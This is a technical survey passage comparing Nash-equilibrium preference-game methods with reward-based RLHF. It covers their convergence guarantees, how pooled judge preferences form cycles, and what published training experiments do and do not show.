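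With a small enough τ and a long enough run, Nash-MD's last policy also gets as close to an unpenalized equilibrium as the developer likes, as measured by the duality gap. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) calls this unclear because Munos and colleagues bound the KL divergence in only one direction, but one direction is enough. By Pinsker's inequality, a small divergence in either direction means that two policies have nearly the same win probability against any opponent, so the last policy's unpenalized gap is close to that of the penalized equilibrium. The penalized equilibrium's gap is at most 2τ log(1/μ_min), where μ_min is the smallest probability μ assigns to any response.

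Online IPO, which samples both responses from the current policy instead of using a fixed dataset, also aims at the penalized equilibrium. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves that the minimizer of the online IPO loss is the penalized equilibrium, and that the average gradient of this loss is the same as that of self-play in the penalized game. These results do not prove that training reaches the equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives guarantees for the last policy of online IPO that hold with high probability and allow policies with shared parameters.

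### Moving the reference policy

A developer can keep the stability of a penalty and still reach the unpenalized equilibrium by updating the reference policy μ. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) solves a penalized game, makes its equilibrium the new μ, and repeats. The paper proves that each new equilibrium is closer in KL divergence to the set of unpenalized equilibria, and that the sequence converges to one of them. Within each round, the last policy converges geometrically to the penalized equilibrium if the step size is small enough relative to the penalty.

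Under Bradley–Terry, each round has the same effect as a step of the basic update with η = 1/τ, except that win probabilities are measured against the new policy instead of the old one. Because y* dominates every other response, its odds over each of them again grow by at least a fixed factor per round. With two responses, a 90% majority for the better one and τ = 0.5, the first four rounds from even odds raise the better response's probability to 69%, 83%, 92% and 96%. With a fixed reference policy, the same penalty would keep that probability at 69%, but it converges to 100% when the reference is updated every round.

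*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives a version of mirror descent whose last policy converges under a carefully chosen step size. The rate depends on a norm of the preference function that may be hard to calculate exactly.

### Which methods reach RLHF's solution

The table gives the limit of each exact method when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, y* is the only best response, and μ gives it positive probability. The labels "last" and "average" show which policy the published guarantee covers.

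| Method | Opponent | Limit | Published guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Current policy | y* | Average, for any update whose average regret vanishes |
| SPPO | Current policy | y* | Average, with a gap of order 1/√T |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Provisional policy | y* | Last, if the equilibrium is unique or one has full support |
| Magnetic preference optimization | Current policy | y* | Last, as the reference policy moves |
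| Nash-MD | Mixture of current policy and μ | Penalized equilibrium | Last, with shrinking steps |
| INPO | Current policy | Penalized equilibrium | Average, with bounded log ratios |
| Online IPO | Current policy | Penalized equilibrium | Last, with high probability |

The first four methods recover the unpenalized RLHF solution exactly, while the other three approach it only as τ goes to zero. For a fixed penalty, none of the seven generally gives the penalized RLHF policy.

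A developer who wants that policy can use the log-odds payoff from the previous section. Under Bradley–Terry, the opponent's reward then cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, and with a penalty of strength β the update becomes

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηβ) μ(y)^(ηβ) exp(η r(y)).

The opponent cancels out of the formula, so the model follows the same path to the same limit whichever policy it plays against. The update solves penalized RLHF, and with η = 1/β it reaches the solution in one step.

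### Responses the policy never samples

These limits assume that the algorithm knows every response's win probability, but in practice a developer learns only about the responses the model generates. Suppose the best response has a one-in-a-million probability under μ and 90% of judges prefer it to the alternative. The exact basic update with η = 1 would raise its probability to one half in 35 steps. But a developer who samples 1,000 responses at the start has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing it, and the update does not directly raise the probability of a response that nobody compares.

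*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that, on some problems, the number of samples INPO needs before its average regret starts to vanish grows at least as fast as e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. This factor is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 485 million for β = 0.05. Reducing the penalty brings the equilibrium closer to the highest-reward response, y*, but can greatly increase the number of comparisons needed to find the equilibrium.

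## What measured preferences and training comparisons show

Whether the preference game and unpenalized RLHF pick the same response depends on the judges' pooled preferences. Three questions are empirical: how often these preferences form cycles over language-model responses, whether the game trains better models than RLHF, and whether any advantage comes from cycles.

### How pooling creates a cycle

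In the three-type population that Munos and colleagues describe, type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂, and each type chooses at random in the other two pairs. If the types are equally common, a third of the judges always choose y₂ over y₁, and half of the remaining two thirds choose it by chance, so P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. In the same way, two thirds of the judges choose y₁ over y₃, and two thirds choose y₃ over y₂, so the population's preferences form a cycle.

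Now let type 1 make up 1/3 − ε of the population and the other two types 1/3 + ε/2 each. The majorities become

- P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = 2/3 − ε/2,
- P(y₁ ≻ y₃) = P(y₃ ≻ y₂) = 2/3 + ε/4.

By the earlier rule for cycles of three responses, the equilibrium gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probabilities

(1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 − ε).

A fitted Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by their Borda scores, which under uniform sampling are 1/2 + ε/4 for y₁, 1/2 − ε/4 for y₂ and 1/2 for y₃. Unpenalized RLHF therefore switches from y₁ to y₂ when ε falls below zero. At ε = 1/30 it chooses y₁, even though a model that always gives y₁ loses 65% of the time to one that always gives y₂.

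The claim that the equilibrium represents a divided population better is plausible when the types are about equally common, but less plausible as their shares diverge. The probability of y₃ always equals type 1's share of the population, even though type 1 is indifferent between y₃ and everything else. If type 1 made up 60% of the judges, the equilibrium would give y₃ 60% of the time and y₂, the response that type 1 favours over y₁, only 20%. The equilibrium protects a player against being beaten, but it doesn't guarantee each group its share.

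Pásztor and colleagues give a version in which every judge has a complete ranking. A share α₁ of judges rank the options A > B > C, α₂ rank them B > C > A, and α₃ rank them C > A > B. If one group is a majority, its top choice is the Condorcet winner. If every share is below one half, the majorities form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives A, B and C with probabilities 1 − 2α₃, 1 − 2α₁ and 1 − 2α₂. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, the probabilities are 50%, 20% and 30%. Under uniform sampling, B has the highest Borda score, so RLHF always gives B, the option the equilibrium gives least often.

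This population contains only three of the six possible rankings. When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of all six rankings at random, about 6% of the resulting populations had a cycle.

### Random rankings and small panels

Cycles become much more likely as the number of responses grows, according to a model that Liu and colleagues analyse. In the model, m judges independently rank n responses, and each response has a positive weight. A judge picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, removes it, picks the next from those that remain, and continues until none are left. The weights stay between two fixed positive numbers however many responses there are. With at least three judges, the probability that the majorities contain a cycle is at least

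1 − c₁ e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on n. A cycle is therefore nearly certain when there are enough responses.

A cycle can coexist with a Condorcet winner, so the more important result for the game is that the winner usually disappears as well. Up to logarithmic factors, the probability that one exists falls as

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. This is n^(−1/2) for three judges, n^(−2/3) for five, and 1/n for any even number.

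A rough calculation explains the rate for three equally weighted judges. Suppose each judge ranks response y within the top fraction x. Two given judges both rank some other response above y with probability up to about x², so about nx² responses beat y on those two votes alone. For y to beat every other response, nx² must be at most about 1, so x must be at most about n^(−1/2). All three judges rank y that high with probability about n^(−3/2). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the probability that there is one is about n · n^(−3/2) = n^(−1/2).

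A judge in this model picks y before y' with probability λ/(λ + λ'), where λ and λ' are the weights of the two responses. This equals σ(log λ − log λ'), so the population from which the judges are drawn follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. The population's preferences have no cycles, and the response with the largest weight is the equilibrium. The cycles in the theorem come from the small number of judges. If all the weights are equal, the population is indifferent between all responses and every policy is an equilibrium, but the majorities of a small panel still form cycles almost surely as n grows.

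For example, suppose each judge prefers y* to any given rival 90% of the time. On a panel of three judges, a rival wins a majority with probability 3(0.1)²(0.9) + (0.1)³ = 0.028, so an average of 2.8 out of 100 rivals beat y*. With 25 judges, the probability that any of the 100 beats it is below 1 in 50,000.

More closely matched responses need more judges. If the population prefers y* to every rival at least 60% of the time, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, limits the probability that y* fails to win every majority to

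(n − 1) e^(−0.02m).

About 300 judges are enough to keep this below 5% for 20 responses, and about 500 are enough for 1,000. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* gets Liu and colleagues' result backwards when it reports that cycles become nearly certain as the number of judges grows. Liu and colleagues hold the number of judges fixed and increase the number of responses.

The theorem's practical importance depends on how a developer uses the labels. A developer who asks the same three people about every prompt and follows their majority faces the cycles it describes. Munos and colleagues define preference as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers one response to another, so in their game the cycles would disappear as the pool of judges grew.

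The theorem has two other limitations. It bounds the weights, so even the worst response must have some fixed minimum chance of beating the best one. Most strings a language model could produce are meaningless and have almost no such chance, so the number of responses that could realistically win is much smaller than the number of strings. The explicit upper bound on the probability of a Condorcet winner is also very loose. With three judges and equal weights, it falls below 1 only when there are more than about 10³⁰ responses. However, simulations by Liu and colleagues match the predicted rate.

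The model's judges differ only by chance, but real people belong to groups with lasting differences in taste, like the types in the examples above, and these differences can also cause cycles. Adding judges makes such a cycle clearer instead of removing it. The frequency of these cycles has to be measured because it cannot be calculated from a model of random rankings.

### Why RLHF may pick the majority's choice anyway

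*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though it can fail to select a Condorcet winner. The explanation rests on the single-label result mentioned earlier. When at most one person labels each comparison, as is usual, the fitted reward follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat.

When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing their votes with a single majority verdict before fitting the reward. This discards the size of each majority, which distorted the fit in the earlier example of the conversation A, the good email B and the misspelt email C. Under majority verdicts, A beats both B and C, and B beats C, so A comes first.

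The method needs enough votes per pair to identify the majority preference correctly. Using a separate panel of 25 judges for each pair, instead of a single judge, raises A's chance of winning both its comparisons from 39% to about 80%.

The explanation also requires data comparing the winner with every rival, and typical reward-modelling datasets are too sparse for that. A simpler explanation for RLHF's success may be that, for most prompts, preferences are close enough to transitive that the fitted reward matches the majority preference.

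### How many judgements a cycle needs

A cycle in a set of labels is weak evidence of a cycle in the population. Suppose three responses are equally good and a separate panel with an odd number of judges decides each pair. The three results are then independent coin tosses, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so the probability of a cycle is 1/4. If the same three judges each rank all three responses at random, the probability falls to 1/18, because no judge's own ranking can contain a cycle.

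To confirm a cycle, a researcher needs to show that all three majorities are real. If each majority is 60%, testing every pair at the 5% level with 300 independent judgements per pair detects the cycle about 90% of the time. If each is 55%, the same detection rate requires about 1,200 judgements per pair. Datasets with one label per pair cannot provide this evidence, however many pairs they contain. Disagreement between judges does not establish a cycle either, since the Bradley–Terry model allows a 51:49 split.

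### Cycles among simulated judges

Pásztor and colleagues measured how often preferences form cycles on HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 dialogues that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model for each attribute, counting simpler and shorter responses as better. They defined the preference for one response over another as the share of the five reward models that scored the first higher. For each prompt in the validation set, they collected 20 responses, five from each of four language models. The majority preferences among the responses contained a cycle for 57% of prompts.

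Because each simulated judge has a complete ranking, these cycles come entirely from pooling the judges' rankings. However, the judges are models, and on held-out data those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence agreed with the human ratings only 59% to 61% of the time, compared with 65% for complexity and 78% for verbosity. Errors in the less accurate models partly randomize their rankings, which can create cycles that the human ratings would not contain.

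Even so, the preferences were much more orderly than random rankings. Five judges who rank three responses at random produce a cycle 6.9% of the time. Twenty responses contain 1,140 sets of three, so random rankings would give an average of about 79 cycles of length three per prompt. In the data, 43% of prompts had no cycle, and 77% had fewer than ten cycles of any length. Some of the 20 responses may have been duplicates, because one of the four models had collapsed to a generic reply. Even if all five of its replies were identical, leaving 16 different responses, random rankings would still give about 39 cycles of length three.

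Pásztor and colleagues also report almost 19 million cycles in total. This total is a poor measure of how widespread cycles are across prompts, because a large group of responses that beat one another can contain thousands of overlapping cycles. The 2.5% of validation prompts with at least 1,000 cycles each account for at least 96% of the total.

The share of prompts without a Condorcet winner, not the 57% figure, measures how often the game's equilibrium differs from the majority's favourite. That share could be much smaller than 57%, because a cycle among poor responses does not affect the equilibrium.

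### An AI judge's preferences between trained models

Munos and colleagues used a larger sample for each pair in their summarization experiment. They compared 14 policies, with 2,000 samples for each of the 91 pairs, and used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, as the judge. The 95% confidence interval for each win rate is at most ±2.3 percentage points.

A version of Nash-MD whose opponent was close to the current policy beat all 13 other policies. Its lowest win rate was 53.0%, about 2.7 standard errors above one half. The other results all fit a single ranking from best to worst, except those among four nearly tied policies. Within this group, RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat another version of Nash-MD 50.1% of the time, and that version beat RLHF 50.1% of the time. The group's margins are all at most 1.2 percentage points, well within sampling error. The table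 therefore contains a clear Condorcet winner and no convincing cycle.

The winner was also close to dominant, since it was the best choice against 12 of the 14 policies, including itself. RLHF did slightly better against the starting model, 99.0% to 98.2%, and against the weakest trained policy, 85.2% to 83.7%.

The Bradley–Terry model still does not fit the win rates. The best policy beat RLHF 59.8% of the time, and RLHF beat the weakest trained policy 85.2% of the time. Multiplying the odds predicts that the best policy would beat the weakest 89.5% of the time, but it did so 83.7% of the time. If the samples are independent, the gap is about five standard errors. Each win rate averages over many prompts and responses, so the gap is not evidence that PaLM 2's preferences between individual summaries violate the model. For the same reason, the lack of cycles between policies does not rule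 out cycles between summaries of the same text.

### Self-play and RLHF on summarization

The same experiment compared training methods. Munos and colleagues trained a preference model and a reward model, each with three billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. They trained each policy for 10,000 steps from the same starting model. In Nash-MD, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the starting model, and the weight on the starting model ranged from 0 (self-play) to 1 (a fixed opponent).

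The next table gives each policy's score against RLHF. The training score comes from the preference model used in training and includes the KL penalty.

| Weight on starting model | Judged by PaLM 2 | Training score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 74.1% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 76.9% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 75.2% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 74.4% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 66.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.0% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 34.0% |
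| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% | 16.7% |

Munos and colleagues say the experiment is not a fair test of the two approaches, because one depends on how good the preference model is and the other on how good the reward model is. They meant it to show that the method works on a language model and did not tune the settings heavily. They add that another study, which tuned each method separately, got somewhat different results.

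Self-play used the same preference model and penalty as the best version of Nash-MD, yet PaLM 2's ratings showed no clear difference between self-play and RLHF. Replacing the reward with a preference game was therefore not enough to produce the gain. A small change to the opponent produced it, though part of the gain may be luck. Raising the weight from 0.125 to 0.25 lowered the win rate by 7.9 percentage points, and raising it to 0.375 increased the win rate by 4.2 points. PaLM 2's sampling error is too small to explain the drop, so training runs probably vary by several points. If so, the best of several versions will look better than it would if Munos and colleagues trained it again.

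Training against a fixed opponent can also give poor results without cyclic preferences, because a much weaker opponent provides little training signal. The policy trained this way beat the starting model 94.3% of the time, compared with 98% to 99% for the strongest policies. The remaining gain is so small that even a weak penalty can outweigh it. Munos and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the policy learned to exploit the preference model's errors against that opponent.

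Every method used models trained on the same fixed dataset, so the results cannot be due to newly collected human comparisons. The accuracy of those models may have affected the results, since the preference model matched human labels at best about 78% of the time and the reward model about 76%.

The penalties may also have contributed. Their strengths were 0.008 for the game and 0.05 for RLHF, but the first is weighed against win probabilities and the second against rewards. With only two responses and Bradley–Terry preferences, these strengths give the same policy if 94% of judges prefer one response. For smaller majorities, the game moves further from the starting model than RLHF does. At 60%, the game multiplies the odds of the preferred response by e^12.5, and RLHF multiplies them by e^8.1.

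In the table, self-play scored 74.1% against RLHF on the measure it was trained on, but 48.9% with PaLM 2 as the judge. This suggests that some of the apparent improvement did not carry over. Part of the gap may come from the KL term in the training score, and part from errors in the smaller preference model that self-play learned to exploit.

### Control tasks

Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on simulated control tasks, where they could choose the structure of the preferences. Their results separate some explanations that the summarization experiment does not.

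In experiments where a single reward determined every preference, Swamy and colleagues found that their method, SPO, learned from fewer samples than a method that repeatedly fitted a reward model. A likely cause is that SPO used the comparisons directly and so avoided the errors of a reward model still being trained. The advantage cannot have come from handling non-transitive preferences, because there were none. When the researchers randomly reversed some of the preferences, SPO performed about as well as the reward-based method and still needed one fewer model.

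In another task, the aim was to collect as much reward as possible in the first three quarters of a run without exceeding a limit in the last quarter. SPO could learn this too. A reward that adds up scores for individual steps cannot express this goal, but a score for the whole run can, so a highest-scoring run still exists.

Only the task that combined groups with conflicting preferences contained real cycles. On that task, SPO consistently found the randomizing equilibrium, while the reward-based method always settled on a policy that did not randomize. The theory predicts this when there is a cycle, but we can't infer from it how common such cycles are among judges of text.

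### Comparisons on newer language models

Pásztor and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, using their five simulated judges for both training and evaluation. For RLHF they used RLOO, which compares several sampled responses to the same prompt. The judges preferred Nash-MD's responses to RLOO's 60.7% of the time. Against the original model, Nash-MD won 72.1% of the time and RLOO 59.3%.

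These judges do form cycles, but a difference in objectives explains the result more simply. RLOO maximized the average of the five rewards, while Nash-MD maximized the number of judges who preferred its response. These objectives can conflict even with only two responses, where a cycle is impossible. Suppose one response scores 3 points higher on both complexity and verbosity and 1 point lower on each of the other three attributes. Its average is higher by (3 + 3 − 1 − 1 − 1)/5 = 0.6, but three of the five judges prefer the other response.

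The scores for each attribute fit this explanation. The table gives the win rates against the original model.

| Attribute | RLOO | Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 89.2% | 76.1% |
| Verbosity | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Coherence | 52.1% | 73.1% |
| Correctness | 38.8% | 63.3% |
| Helpfulness | 32.2% | 64.5% |

RLOO had learned to give a short, generic refusal, which scored well for simplicity and brevity but poorly for helpfulness. Standard RLHF would instead fit one reward to the judges' pooled votes. That reward would follow the Borda score and, like the game, would depend on how many judges prefer a response. Comparing Nash-MD with a policy trained on that reward would better test whether the game itself helps.

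The penalty is another possible cause. Both methods used a strength of 0.001, which restrains the game more than reward maximization when differences in reward are larger than differences in win probability. In the experiments with larger models, RLOO also ran for fewer steps than Nash-MD (1,000 versus 1,500). Pásztor and colleagues say that RLOO converged sooner.

They also trained an eight-billion-parameter model with their own Leader–Follower game. The comparison is a model trained from the same starting point and prompts with DPO, a method based on the Bradley–Terry model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, the ranking depends on whether the score corrects for GPT-4's preference for longer responses.

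| Model | Win rate corrected for length | Uncorrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% |

Pásztor and colleagues conclude that their method achieves substantially higher win rates, but this is true only of the corrected scores, and the Leader's advantage there is small. The Follower also benefits from seeing a first answer before it writes. The Leader and Follower learned from their own latest responses, with feedback from a 70-billion-parameter judge model, while the DPO model learned from responses and feedback from frontier models. Fresh data or a different judge could explain the result even if the preferences contained no cycles.

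### A test that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would run both training methods with each of two artificial judges. One could be the panel of five reward models that Pásztor and colleagues built, whose votes produce cyclic preferences. The other would follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a single reward fitted to the panel's votes, so its preferences would match the panel's as closely as the model allows but contain no cycles.

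The experimenter would give RLHF and the game the same number of comparisons, sampled from each method's own latest policies, and use them to train a model of the same size for each method. The experimenter would run each method with several penalty strengths and compare policies that had moved the same KL distance from the starting model. Repeated runs would show how much the results vary by chance.

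If the game still did better with the Bradley–Terry judge, cycles could not be the reason. The experimenter could then replace the trained preference and reward models with the judge's exact probabilities and rewards. If the advantage disappeared, it would have come from more accurate estimates. Repeating the runs on a fixed dataset would measure the value of fresh data. The experimenter could also run a game with the log-odds payoff, which under the Bradley–Terry judge has exactly the same solution as RLHF at the same penalty. Any remaining difference between that game and RLHF would come from the training algorithm.

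An advantage that appeared only with the voting judge could still have two causes. Cycles could leave some prompts without a Condorcet winner, or the fitted reward could fail to select a winner that exists. To distinguish them, the experimenter could sample responses to each prompt, compute the panel's exact majorities, and separate the prompts with a Condorcet winner from those without one. If the game's advantage came mostly from prompts with a winner, a developer might get the same benefit by fitting the reward to majority verdicts, as Xiao and colleagues propose. If it came mostly from prompts without one, no single reward could reproduce it.

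Human judges would make the experiment much more expensive. At 300 judgements per pair, comparing five responses to one prompt would take 3,000 judgements. A practical study could use the artificial judges to find the kinds of prompt most likely to produce cycles, such as those where brevity conflicts with helpfulness, and collect human judgements only for these. This would show whether cycles occur in human judgements, but not how common they are, because the prompts would not be chosen at random.
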